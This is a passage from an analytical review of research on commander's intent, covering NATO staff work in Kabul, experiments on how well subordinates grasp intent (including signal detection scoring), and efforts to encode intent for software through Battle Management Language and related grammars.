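In the summer of 2004, two more officers arrived from Canada to help the finance minister, Ashraf Ghani, decide what to do first. The resulting paper, "Creating a National Economy", proposed concentrating money and effort in selected regions, especially the rural areas that produced opium, with committees to co-ordinate the work in each district. Because elections were due that autumn and ministers might change, a small group of officers briefed several officials in Kabul who seemed likely to remain influential. They also approached Western ambassadors, aid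 organisations, and the separate American-led coalition command, and gave copies of the paper to consultants and contractors. They ran out of time to consult the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank.

The staff built a common aim from the other organisations' aims, rather than conveying a commander's intent to subordinates in the usual way, and they meant the Afghan government to lead. They relied almost entirely on explicit means, such as documents, briefings, telephone calls and e-mail, because the organisations had no shared computer system. Soldiers from different NATO armies had at least some doctrine and training in common, but an aid worker and an infantry officer had much less, and a few months in Kabul gave them little time to acquire more. The officers could agree an objective with the agencies in a meeting, but had no similarly quick way to agree how much risk to a convoy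 was acceptable.

Coombs and Hillier write that a network "united by shared intent" made it possible to act before factional opponents did, but they give no example. The acceptance they report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because organisations are likely to approve a plan compiled from their own objectives and can do so without changing anything they were going to do. Disagreement is more likely over which region gets money first, and responses on that question were more mixed. The ambassadors showed "varying degrees of interest", and the aid organisations supported some or all of the ideas.

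The chapter is also a participants' account. Hillier commanded the operation, Coombs interviewed him during it, and both thank the staff officers whose work they describe. It is therefore a good source for what the staff intended and whom they briefed, but a poor one for what the ministers and aid workers privately thought, or for whether the approach worked better than the alternatives would have. Coombs and Hillier do not explain where the figure of 40 per cent comes from, and the rotation ended before most of the plan could have had any effect.

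Evidence from outside the headquarters would help show whether the organisations had come to share an intent or had only endorsed a document. Sean Maloney, a historian at Canada's Royal Military College, visited the NATO headquarters and the German provincial reconstruction teams at Kunduz and Feyzabad between 2004 and 2006, according to Snyder's (2010) review of his book *Confronting the Chaos*. The most useful records from such places would be of decisions that nobody in Kabul had anticipated, some made by people who had heard the briefings and some by people who had not.

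## Experiments on whether subordinates grasp intent

Researchers can test whether subordinates grasp a commander's intent by giving them a decision that nobody anticipated. They can have a commander issue an order, then change the situation and compare what the subordinates do with what the commander wanted. They can also show subordinates a series of statements about the commander's intent, some of them false, and see which ones the subordinates accept. Stewart reviewed eight studies of these kinds in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book.

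### Changing the situation after the order

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares an army unit with an air traffic control network or the control room of a nuclear power station. In each, a distant supervisor works through people on the spot, who often face situations the supervisor's plans don't cover. The paper cites an earlier field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct solution departed from the prescribed procedure in 78 per cent of cases.

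In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, describes his study of how well subordinates in four active battalions grasped what their superior wanted. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counter-attack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included an intent statement. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They believed that the exercise was practice in preparing orders.

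An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, they had completed the task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders thought aloud on video while deciding. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched the one he had expected.

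Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53 per cent). Shattuck discounted six of the 17. In three cases the company commander had stayed where he was because he had misread the information, and this happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of all responses.

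Subordinates can therefore respond correctly without understanding their superior's intent. They can also understand it and still respond wrongly. One company commander decided to move his unit when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank. He may have known exactly what his superior wanted and misjudged only how long the move would take. Stewart calls understanding of intent necessary but not sufficient for a suitable course of action, but the three company commanders who responded correctly by luck show that it is not strictly necessary.

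Stewart also thinks Shattuck's standard was too strict. The battalion commanders compared each response with the course of action they had in mind, rather than asking whether it fell within their intent. By that broader test, the three officers thinking along the right lines should count, which raises the share to 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 rejected responses might count too, although Shattuck found plain errors behind some of the failures. Finding out how many would pass would require going back to the battalion commanders.

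The figure of 34 per cent is uncertain for other reasons. Even if the 32 responses had been independent, 11 matches would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, since each officer gave two and only four battalion commanders did the judging. The study also lacks a baseline. Two officers with the same training will sometimes choose the same response without having discussed the operation. Shattuck could have estimated how often this happens by showing the situation reports to company commanders from another battalion who had read only the brigade order.

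The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer matched more often. This fits poorly with Pigeau and McCann's expectation that implicit intent grows through prolonged contact. With 16 officers and so strict a standard, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Shattuck also thought the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to both reports. If he was right, the experiment mainly tested whether officers could use explicit intent, and long acquaintance had less to contribute.

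Subordinates who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the order, and recognised that they had to co-ordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally did not mention the intent statement. Some waited for more information, and some kept to their assigned task although an event next to them threatened the whole battalion. In a few cases superior and subordinate disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term such as "delay", which is a gap in the military layer of the intent pyramid, even though they served in the same army and shared the same doctrine.

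Shattuck wants commanders to go beyond intent statements and "impart presence", so that subordinates respond as their superior would if he could see the situation through their eyes. Stewart objects that this could suppress subordinates' creativity, though it improves co-ordination. He also suggests using the method to compare the battalion commanders' written orders with the responses they expected, which could show how much of each expected response the order had left unstated.

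### Agreeing with one another but not with the commander

Peter Murphy used a quicker test during the Australian Army's Headline 2000 experiment. He gave brigade commanders and their subordinate battle group commanders a one-sentence situation, separate from the events of the main exercise, and four possible reactions. Each commander ranked the reactions independently.

Murphy had too few participants for a formal analysis, so he only described the patterns. Some commanders and their teams agreed closely. In one scenario, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another, but their answers did not match their superior's.

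A rank correlation can measure such a pattern. It runs from 1, when two people rank the options in the same order, to −1, when one order is the reverse of the other. The rankings below are invented.

| Option | Brigade commander | Subordinate A | Subordinate B | Subordinate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the position | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Withdraw to the river | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Counter-attack at once | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
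| Reinforce the neighbouring unit | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B agree perfectly, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with C. Their correlations with the brigade commander are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. A researcher who measured only how closely the subordinates' mental models matched would rate this an excellent team, even though they would all counter-attack together against their commander's wishes.

Murphy's three subordinates must have shared something, perhaps habits from training, their own discussion of the plan, or awareness of a danger that their superior had missed. But common intent has to include the commander's intent, so a high score among peers is not enough to show it.

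Murphy reports asking participants to consider their commander's intent and rank the reactions from most to least likely to occur. Stewart points out a problem with this wording and assumes that Murphy meant most to least appropriate. Participants who took the instruction literally may have predicted what the brigade would do, including its mistakes, instead of reporting what the commander would want.

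Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, also measured interpretation by having people rank courses of action and calculating rank correlations. They used a simulated law enforcement task to examine how shared interpretation affected subordinates' ability to adapt. This is the right effect to examine because a measure of shared intent is useful only if people who score well on it also cope better when circumstances change.

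Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo proposed a method that Stewart describes as untested. A senior commander reads the orders written one or two levels down and is asked whether they use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. Stewart likes that the question does not require any particular solution. But because of the word "best", a commander could think that an order was well within the intent and still answer no, if another arrangement of the forces would have been slightly better.

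### Separating understanding from a readiness to agree

Asking people to judge true and false statements allows researchers to test many more people at once, but the answers need careful scoring. Someone who accepts every statement will get all the true ones right without understanding anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse how people pick out a signal from background noise, deals with this problem. In a test of intent, the true statements are the signals.

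A participant who accepts a true statement scores a hit, and one who rejects it a miss. Accepting a false statement is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. If H is the share of true statements that a person accepts and F the share of false ones, then the person's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Half the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. A person with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.30 therefore has a d′ of about 1.05. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.15 and the hit rate stays the same, d′ rises to about 1.56. A d′ of zero means the person accepts false statements as readily as true ones.

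The groups in this table are invented.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct answers, if half the statements are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 70% |
| Command group | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 77.5% |
| Logistics staff | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 70% |
| Visitors who agree with almost everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 50% |

The planners and the logistics staff give the same share of correct answers, but they make different mistakes because the logistics staff are more willing to accept a doubtful statement. If two-thirds of the statements had been true, the logistics staff's score would have risen to about 77 per cent, while the planners' would have stayed at 70.

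Willingness to accept statements is called bias, and it can change without any change in understanding. If the planners rejected more of the statements they were unsure about, they would reject more true statements as well as more false ones. By the time their false-alarm rate had fallen to 0.15, their hit rate would have fallen to about 0.50. The command group in the table has a hit rate of 0.70 at that false-alarm rate, so it must be better than the planners at telling true statements from false ones.

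### Language and distance from the commander

Andrew Leggatt applied this method in Multinational Experiment 3, which the US Joint Forces Command ran over two weeks in February 2004. A temporary coalition tried out effects-based planning, in which staff start from the effects their commander wants and work back to the actions that might produce them. Staff in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States worked as one headquarters over a secure network. NATO ran a second headquarters in a single building.

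The commander, a major general in the US Marine Corps, helped word the statements. On each of four days he chose six from a pool of 15. More than 100 participants marked each one true or false as a description of his intent and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The statements were not supposed to repeat the published guidance word for word. Since the commander picked those he thought reflected his intent most accurately, the test probably left out matters he had not decided.

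Participants in the English-speaking countries did about equally well, but those in the non-English-speaking countries scored significantly lower. Leggatt attributed this to language. Stewart notes that these participants may have misunderstood the intent, the test statements or both, and that only misunderstanding the intent would matter much in an operation. They were as confident as everyone else, so they may not have known they were missing anything. Stewart also suggests that they understood the words but found it harder to perceive the implicit part of the intent, or to fit the plan to their own tacit knowledge and values.

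National habits may have contributed as well. Farrell, who worked on the same experiment, observed on the first day that the Germans expected high-level guidance from the commander, the British expected him to be closely involved in planning, and the Americans were somewhere in between. Someone who expects little detail from a commander may interpret the detail they do get differently. Language is hard to separate from the other ways French and German staff officers differ from American ones, because France and Germany were the only non-English-speaking countries in the distributed headquarters.

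Leggatt also compared the staff's functional teams, such as plans, logistics and knowledge management. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation performed better, and the best of them was also the most confident. All the teams were about equally good at recognising true statements, but the better teams were more likely to reject false ones. Leggatt found that these teams were also more conservative, tending to reject statements they were unsure about. Caution alone would have made them reject more true statements too, as it did the invented planners, so the better teams probably did understand more.

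Stewart suggests that the false statements made the difference because commanders seldom state the outcomes they want to avoid. Only five of Klein's 35 intent statements included them. A staff officer can recognise a true statement by remembering the order, but can reject a false one only by knowing the limits that the order left out. On this view, the teams near the commander had a better grasp of his implicit intent, perhaps because they had spent more time with him and his immediate staff.

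The hypothesis fits Pigeau and McCann's solution space, in which implicit intent is the boundary of what is acceptable. But it depends on what kind of false statements Leggatt used. In the relief operation, for example, an officer can reject the statement that the company may leave the road after a week by remembering that the order specified thirty days, but needs more than the order to reject the statement that a small toll is acceptable. Stewart wanted to know whether the false statements described outcomes that the commander wished to avoid, or only things that were unimportant or irrelevant to him.

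People were also not assigned to teams at random, so the officers near the commander may have been more experienced, or may have helped draft the guidance they were later tested on. A fairer test would move people of similar ability between teams before the exercise.

### Seventy per cent correct

Farrell analysed answers to the same 24 statements and found that participants marked 70 per cent correctly, with no significant change over the four days. Their average confidence was 5 out of 7. Someone who guessed every answer would get 17 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, so a whole headquarters averaging 70 per cent was doing more than guessing.

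The 70 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Farrell places it between low and medium common intent, because guessing would give 50 per cent and full understanding 100. A percentage does not measure bias, as the invented example of the planners and logistics staff shows. It also depends on how difficult the statements were. Farrell assumed that they were equally difficult, and thought that multinational participants, including native speakers of English, might have had trouble interpreting them.

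Leggatt and Farrell disagree about what the statements tested. Leggatt describes them as a mixture of implicit and explicit issues, while Farrell thought they dealt only with explicit intent and reports a general view that they did not probe implicit intent enough. The number of participants also differs. Leggatt reports that 105 people completed all four sets, but Farrell says that only the distributed headquarters, which had about 64 people, answered. Stewart thinks the two researchers probably analysed different sets of data, which would explain the different numbers but not why they classified the same statements so differently.

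### Asking staff about one another's actions

Farrell designed three other measures for the experiment. For one, observers were to watch the sessions in which the commander gave guidance, noting how long they lasted, what people asked and whether their body language suggested understanding. But the sessions were half-hour one-way briefings to staff who sat looking at their screens. He also tried counting how often somebody had to intervene to put the planning back on course. There were many interventions, but the experiment's controllers formally recorded only a few, and the staff were inventing procedures as they went along. Farrell admits that it is difficult to tell whether the interventions caused the low common intent or resulted from it.

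His remaining measure was action consistency. The headquarters had five staff groups: the command group, planners, operators, information superiority and knowledge management. After each main step of the planning, members of each group rated how consistent the other four groups' actions were with their own group's actions, and then with the commander's intent. The scale ran from 1, "totally inconsistent", to 7, "totally consistent".

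Farrell combined the ratings by treating a group's answers as a vector with one dimension for each person and comparing it with the vector that would result if everyone answered 7. The comparison yields a percentage for consistency and a separate figure for how far the members disagree. For example, three planners who all answer 5 get the same consistency percentage as three who answer 7, 5 and 3, but only the second group shows disagreement.

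| Percentage consistency | Distributed headquarters, on five days | NATO headquarters, on three days |
|---|---|---|
| With the rater's own group | 62–64 | 58–64 |
| With the commander's intent | 66–70 | 65–66 |

Farrell counted scores above 80 per cent as high common intent and scores below 70 as low, and concluded that common intent was low to medium in the distributed headquarters. He calls these ranges arbitrary and says that they need validation. If he had put the line between low and medium at 60 instead of 70, every score for the distributed headquarters would have been medium.

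Farrell also compared the ratings that two groups gave each other. On the first day the planners rated the command group 71 per cent consistent with themselves, while the command group rated the planners 83 per cent, a gap of 12 points. Farrell took a small gap as evidence of common intent between them. This is doubtful, because the gap would also be small if each group thought the other was working against it. For example, if both gave ratings of 30 per cent, the gap would be zero.

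The differences between groups may be more informative than the totals. The command group generally thought that the staff's actions were highly consistent with its own and the commander's intent, while operators often rated their colleagues' actions at 50 per cent or less. A commander who relied on the command group's impressions would have thought that the staff was acting in line with the intent. However, the difference may reflect how much the operators could see from where they worked, or how much each group liked the new planning method. Farrell suspected that some participants had confused "actions" in the question with the "actions" that were a technical part of the plan.

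Farrell considers it significant that three of his four measures pointed to low or medium common intent. But one of the three was the count of interventions, which he could not interpret with confidence, and the other two depended on where he set the cutoffs. The headquarters did struggle, and neither it nor the NATO headquarters produced the order that was meant to conclude the planning. Low common intent may have contributed, but Farrell thought the format of the order needed more development.

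Comparing the distributed and NATO headquarters would not have shown much either. He lists at least 18 differences between them that could have affected the result, including their missions, their experience and how well colleagues already knew one another.

He used action consistency again in Multinational Experiment 4. According to *Using the Multinational Experiment 4 (MNE4) Modeling and Simulation Federation* (2012), the experiment ran in February and March 2006 and explored how a coalition could combine its diplomatic, informational, military and economic power. This time, observers and analysts who had watched staff meetings rated how well each group understood the commander's orders and guidance. Farrell and his colleagues treated these ratings as a measure of explicit intent, and the participants' own ratings of action consistency as a measure of implicit intent.

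Understanding of orders and action consistency both rose over the three weeks. The headquarters whose staff worked in one place scored higher than the distributed one on action consistency, and on understanding of orders at five of six measurement points. Farrell and his colleagues interpreted the rise in action consistency as a sign of how long implicit intent takes to develop. This fits what Pigeau and McCann expect, but the staff were also getting used to the software, the scenario and the questionnaire, which could also explain the rise.

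Stewart doubts whether the two measures separate explicit from implicit intent. An observer has to rely on his or her own understanding of the orders to judge whether other people have understood them, and people's behaviour in meetings will reflect both kinds of intent. Groups may act consistently because they have all read the same order. In the 2004 experiment, Farrell had used action consistency as an indirect measure of common intent as a whole, and the questions had not since changed in a way that would make them a test of implicit intent.

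Stewart finds it interesting that neutral observers and participants gave similar results. Their agreement makes it less likely that the ratings reflected only the participants' morale. But it cannot show that either group was rating intent, because both would also be impressed by a headquarters that ran more smoothly.

### Better connections, worse scores

The US Army Research Laboratory and the Singapore Armed Forces ran an experiment in October 2006 to find out whether better collaboration software would help a multinational force. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues adapted Leggatt's test for the experiment (*Interpreting Commander's Intent*, 2007). The participants, almost all Singaporean, staffed a task force headquarters and two brigades in a fictional peace-enforcement operation. The experiment had two runs, with different people in most of the roles.

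In Run 1, participants had text chat, e-mail, a shared drive and any meetings they could hold in person. In Run 2 they also had video conferencing, voice calls over the network, shared maps and whiteboards, and software for editing documents together. The researchers expected Run 2 to score higher. In each run they administered 24 statements in three sets, revising the later sets as the operation developed.

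Mean d′ was 1.35 in Run 1 and only 0.49 in Run 2, a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. If participants had no bias, these figures would correspond to about 75 and 60 per cent correct. Only 21 people in Run 1 and 23 in Run 2 completed all three sets. Thomas and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.10, but these are too small to fit their test statistic and look more like standard errors. If so, the two groups overlapped a good deal, whereas standard deviations that small would mean that hardly anyone in Run 2 did as well as the weakest people in Run 1.

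An individual's d′ is unstable in such a short test. It cannot be calculated for a person with no false alarms, so the researchers replaced a rate of 0 with 0.01. If 12 of the 24 statements were false, a participant who wrongly accepted one of them would have a d′ almost one point lower than someone with the same hit rate who accepted none. Averaging over about twenty people reduces this instability but does not remove it.

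The runs differed in more than software. In Run 1, 67 per cent of participants had served in stability or peace operations, compared with 18 per cent of those who answered the question in Run 2. The Run 1 commander had a stronger presence and gave his brigades direct tasks. He also appointed a crisis manager whose only job was to make sure, through meetings and messages to the brigade commanders, that everyone understood the commander's intent. The Run 2 commander consulted his staff more and encouraged them to use every tool. His signal officers followed as many as eight chats on one screen, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that the tools may have overwhelmed the staff. The researchers also revised the statements for each run, so one set may have been harder than the other.

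The experiment counts against the expectation that better connections would improve understanding regardless of who was commanding and how, but it does not show that better software harms understanding. Thomas and colleagues similarly conclude that additional technology is not a solution by itself. The result is only loosely consistent with Pigeau and McCann's argument against network-centric warfare, because the researchers did not measure reasoning ability, commitment or shared principles.

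Participants in the two runs were about equally confident in their answers. Thomas and colleagues take this to mean that the statements were about equally difficult. Given the gap in performance, it is more likely that people in Run 2 did not realise how much they had misunderstood, as may have happened to the non-English-speaking participants in Leggatt's study.

The few statements that Thomas and colleagues print show that such a test can mix recall of stated intent with understanding of implicit intent. One false statement was that the commander's main objective was to capture a certain territory, which anyone who remembered the stated objective could reject. Another was that media credit for the task force after the recapture of a naval facility would be in line with his intent, while a true one was that he wanted the military's positive activities to receive media attention. The two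 publicity statements may come from different runs, but a participant who judged both would have to know that a commander can want good coverage without wanting the credit. Stewart has this kind of judgment in mind, rather than recall of a stated objective, when he says that rejecting a false statement draws on implicit intent.

Thomas and colleagues also treat commander's intent and situational awareness as interchangeable, so a low score is ambiguous. A participant might understand what the commander wanted but be wrong about what was happening.

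### Changing the wording, or talking it through

Some researchers have tried to improve understanding of intent. *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* describes an experiment in which teams in a gaming environment received one of two intent statements, only one of which expressed the goal with authority. The researchers expected the authoritative wording to help people commit the goal to explicit memory, which people can consciously recall, and so build a better shared mental model. Teams that received this wording did significantly better on measures of team process.

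Explicit memory concerns recall and is a different idea from explicit intent, but the experiment still bears on the explicit part of intent. It suggests that commanders can influence how a team works by changing how they phrase an aim. Better process scores do not show that the teams understood the commander more fully, because process measures record how a team goes about its work. A forceful sentence may simply have made the teams take the task more seriously, which Pigeau and McCann would count as a gain in commitment.

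Jules Molloy and her colleagues, whose survey of British service members Stewart also used, built a computer-based tool for training people to understand intent. Up to four trainees write their own orders based on a higher formation's orders, answer questions about how they understood the intent, and revise their orders after the situation changes. The exercise resembles Shattuck's experiment, but the software does not score the trainees, and an instructor reads their answers and leads a discussion. Molloy reports that people who tried the prototype found it valuable, which is a reason to develop it but doesn't show that it works.

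Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, started from Pigeau and McCann's distinction and tried to speed up the sharing of implicit intent. Their tool is a folding card that fits in a soldier's notebook. A company commander uses it to invent a scenario, asks the platoon leaders and sergeants "what if" questions, and has them explain the reasons for their answers before giving his or her own. In one sample scenario, the commander has stated that the mission comes first and people always, and that leaders should help soldiers stay in touch with their families. A soldier returning from leave reports that he saw a comrade's wife flirting in a bar, and asks what to do. The stated intent does not settle this, so the discussion has to bring out what the commander would want.

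In a field study with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, Orvis and colleagues found that shared interpretation of the commander's intent and team cohesion both increased after two hours of discussion exercises. Two hours is far less than the years that Stewart thinks a force needs. The discussions probably dealt with unstated preferences that the commander could put into words when asked, which would make the exercise closer to good dialogue than to socialisation. The rise in cohesion also raises a problem of construct validity, because soldiers who have enjoyed a discussion with their commander may be readier to believe that they think alike.

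Orvis and colleagues define implicit intent partly as the ideal solution the leader envisions, and they want subordinates to predict the leader's reaction closely enough to imitate it. This is closer to Shattuck's "presence" than to Pigeau and McCann's boundaries. An officer who learned the commander's limits but preferred a different solution within them might score badly on a measure that rewards imitation.

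### The missing criterion

Psychologists check a new measure against an independent standard called a criterion. Stewart found in 2008 that nobody had validated one for common intent, which is why Farrell had to choose his thresholds arbitrarily. Without a criterion, the results of different experiments can't be compared either. Shattuck's 34 per cent is a share of matching decisions, Farrell's 70 per cent is a share of correct answers to 24 statements, and the d′ of 1.35 in Run 1 measures how well people separated true statements from false ones, so these figures don't show which of the three groups understood its commander best. Farrell and Stewart both ask how much common intent a team needs to perform well, but that question can't be answered without a criterion.

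Stewart thinks true/false statements are the most promising method, because researchers can use them to ask about the whole range of possible solutions, including those the commander would reject. But none of the studies he reviews formally analysed how far each statement depended on explicit or implicit intent. Leggatt included both kinds of statement but did not report their results separately. Stewart recommends that future researchers vary the kinds of statement systematically. A simple set for the relief operation might look like this.

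| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on the order** | The trucks should eventually travel without a military escort. | The company may leave the road after a week. |
| **Depends on what the order leaves out** | The company should speak to the elders before searching a house. | The company may let armed men keep a little of the food if the rest gets through. |

Researchers would still have to decide which row each statement belonged in, and Leggatt and Farrell's disagreement suggests that they should not rely on their own judgement. They could instead give the written order to three groups of officers: strangers from another country's army, strangers from the commander's own army, and the commander's staff. Statements that even the foreign officers marked correctly would depend mostly on the text, or on principles common to both armies. Statements that only officers of the commander's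 own army marked correctly would probably depend on their shared training and culture. Statements that only the staff marked correctly would depend on knowing this commander. If Stewart's hypothesis is right, the staff's advantage over strangers should be greater for false statements than for true ones.

Such a test would score subordinates against the commander's answers, so researchers would also need to know how stable those answers are. They could ask the commander to mark the same statements again two weeks later. If he changed one answer in ten, a subordinate who scored 90 per cent would agree with him as closely as he agreed with himself.

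## Attempts to represent intent for machines

Unlike the staff officers in these experiments, most military software of the time could not read an order in ordinary prose. Simulations, planning tools and C2 systems needed orders as data, broken into fields that take values from a fixed list. Unit names and times fit this form easily. The execution paragraph, which contains the commander's intent, is mostly free text. From the 2000s onwards, several researchers tried to structure it too.

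### A grammar for orders

Attempts to represent intent for machines built on Battle Management Language (BML), an artificial language whose designers wanted people, simulations and robots to interpret orders and reports in the same way. A task in BML has five fields: who, what, when, where and why. *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (2009), a set of slides by Per Gustavsson of the Swedish defence company Saab, lists a division's tasks in this form.

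| Who | What | When | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised brigade 1 | Attack | On order | Its zone | Fix the first enemy regiment |
| Mechanised brigade 2 | Attack | On order | Its zone | Penetrate the second enemy regiment |
| Armoured brigade 1 | Follow mechanised brigade 2 and take over its mission | On order | Its zone | Seize an objective |

(To fix an enemy unit is to stop it from moving away.)

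The first two brigades have the same entries for what and when, and both attack in a zone, so their tasks differ mainly in the Why field. If the enemy starts to withdraw, the first brigade has to prevent it, while the second brigade's way through may have opened. The Why field therefore contains a little of the commander's intent, enough to judge whether a task still makes sense. It does not include the reason the division wants the first regiment held. An officer who reads the three rows together will probably infer that the regiment must not interfere with the breakthrough next to it, but that connection is not in any field.

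A list of fields also has no rules for combining them into longer statements. In *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* (2007), Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade argued that a tasking language could be formal and still express a commander's goals and concept of operations if it had a grammar based on linguistic principles. They chose Lexical Functional Grammar, which linguists use to describe natural languages. In this grammar, the verb determines which other elements a sentence needs. A sentence is complete if it contains all of them, and coherent if it contains no elements that the verb cannot take. "The company seized" is incomplete, and "the company slept the bridge" is incoherent. Software can use similar checks to reject an order to seize that does not specify what to seize.

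Hieb and Schade also claimed that C2 systems could not achieve this expressiveness by exchanging information through a shared data model, including the standard one that a multinational programme had developed for the purpose. A data model is like a dictionary of agreed entries for units, places and activities, whereas a grammar specifies how to combine the entries into statements. The claim is plausible, but a working grammar shows only that grammars can provide this expressiveness, not that a richer data model would fail to. The grammar also checks only form, so it would accept a complete and coherent order to seize the wrong hill.

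### Working back from the end state

Gustavsson's slides place intent within a model of planning. In this model, a decision-maker perceives the situation and forms an intent, which represents the desired end state. Effects produce the end state, actions cause the effects, and the order describes the actions, the effects or both. Planning software can work back from the end state to actions that might bring it about.

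Gustavsson accepts that an intent may exist only in someone's mind until an order expresses it, but he requires it to be explicit when several people and systems have to work with it. He calls common intent idealised because it allows no discrepancy between the participants. He proposes "common mission intent" instead, which is limited to one operation and the organisations, area and time involved. Outside that scope, the participants may have different goals. This limited intent is much easier to write down than everything officers come to share over many years in the same army.

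In his grammar, a commander's intent consists of an expanded purpose, key tasks, an end state, and any number of "expressives", which describe the commander's style. The first three come from the US Army's field manual. To show how the end state works, he describes an operation around Skavsta, a Swedish airport. According to the prose version, the airport must be in working order and usable by friendly aircraft, and direct fire, surface-to-air missiles or mortars must not be able to affect it. The encoded version has three lines, each with the place, a start time and the label "fact":

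- The airport is operational.
- Friendly air assets are operational there.
- No mortar fire occurs there.

The third line leaves out direct fire and missiles, which two more lines would fix. It also turns a statement about what the enemy could do into one about what happens. An enemy company that has its mortars within range of the runway but has not fired them satisfies the encoding but violates the prose. The second line has a similar fault, since an airport can be usable when no aircraft are there. This is a short example for a slide, and the grammar could probably express a better version, such as the absence of enemy mortars within a given distance. But somebody would first have to notice the error, and formal checks would not catch it because all three lines are well formed.

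### A field for the commander's style

Expressives are the most ambitious part of the scheme because they cover matters commanders usually leave unsaid. Gustavsson lists eight: experience, risk-taking, use of power and force, diplomacy, ethics, norms, creativity, and unorthodox behaviour. Each entry has a style and a value, such as a low use of force.

The slides give one example of how such an entry could change a decision. The commander wants to suppress an enemy company's mortar fire. The software has a list of possible actions, each with a verb, a unit to carry it out and Gustavsson's figure for the likelihood that it will work.

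| Action against the enemy company | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

Without further guidance, the best choice is for the aircraft to destroy the company. If the commander's style is a low use of force, destroying the company (the top row) is ruled out, because doctrine ranks disrupting and diverting as less violent. The best remaining choice is for the infantry to disrupt the company, which has a 60 per cent chance of success, 30 percentage points lower than the aircraft's chance of destroying it.

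The example represents a preference that an ordinary order might well omit, in a form that software can apply. But it treats the preference as an absolute limit. If the infantry's chance of disrupting the enemy were 15 per cent instead of 60, the rule would still exclude the aircraft, although a commander who generally avoids force might use them to protect a hospital flight that was about to land. The rule also ranks verbs without considering who acts. An infantry company that attacks to disrupt another may cause more deaths than two aircraft that destroy a mortar position. The example works only because doctrine already ranks these verbs by violence. The slides contain no such ranking for diplomacy, ethics or creativity, so it is unclear what a program should do with the entry "creativity: high".

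Gustavsson, Hieb and three colleagues introduced expressives in a 2008 conference paper, which Holder (2017) summarises in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*. The 2008 paper defined the implicit content of intent as what people develop over a longer period, including the expressives and the concepts, policies, laws and doctrine that military and civilian organisations, nations and coalitions agree on. The expressives correspond roughly to the personal layer of the intent pyramid, although "ethics" and "norms" extend into the layers below. The 2009 rule has no field for laws and doctrine, so a reader must already know them.

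The 2008 paper gives the example of a Nordic battle group whose commander prefers to use little violence. The group's own members would take this for granted, but partners from other countries might not, so the commander states it in the expressives field. Commanders can use the field to make an expectation explicit, much as in Pigeau and McCann's externalisation. The field is useful mainly to readers who lack the background, and it covers only expectations that the commander has noticed and can summarise in a word or two.

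*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) offers the scheme as a contribution to two standards for exchanging orders and scenarios between C2 systems and simulations. Gustavsson's doctoral thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, describes demonstrations in existing C2 systems and simulators, which he interprets as showing that systems can represent, exchange, visualise and execute intent in this form. The demonstrations are an engineering result, but they do not show whether a recipient of the encoded intent responds to an unforeseen event as the commander would wish, which is what Shattuck tested with his company commanders.

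Gustavsson and Hieb (2013), in *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, extended the argument to forces made up of people and robots, in which both have to interpret the same intent. More recently, Hieb has worked on C2 networks. Raz, Hieb and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command-and-Control Systems*, offer a conceptual framework for them. (In intent-based networking, an operator specifies what a computer network should achieve and software works out how to configure it, so the intent concerns the network more than the mission.)

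### The relief order in fields

The order to secure a relief area is a fair test of this kind of encoding because it is short and clear. The table uses Gustavsson's four parts and adds a field for constraints, which contains the answer the battalion commander gave at the briefing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expanded purpose | Relief agencies distribute food and medicine |
| Key task 1 | Company secures the town by 12.00 on Friday, to enable distribution |
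| Key task 2 | Company secures the airfield road by 12.00 on Friday, to enable distribution |
| Key task 3 | Company keeps both secure for 30 days from 12.00 on Friday, to enable distribution |
| End state | By day 30, the agencies' trucks reach points 1 to 5 every day without a military escort |
| Constraint | On days 1 to 7, soldiers may ride with the trucks if the agency asks |
| Expressives | None stated |

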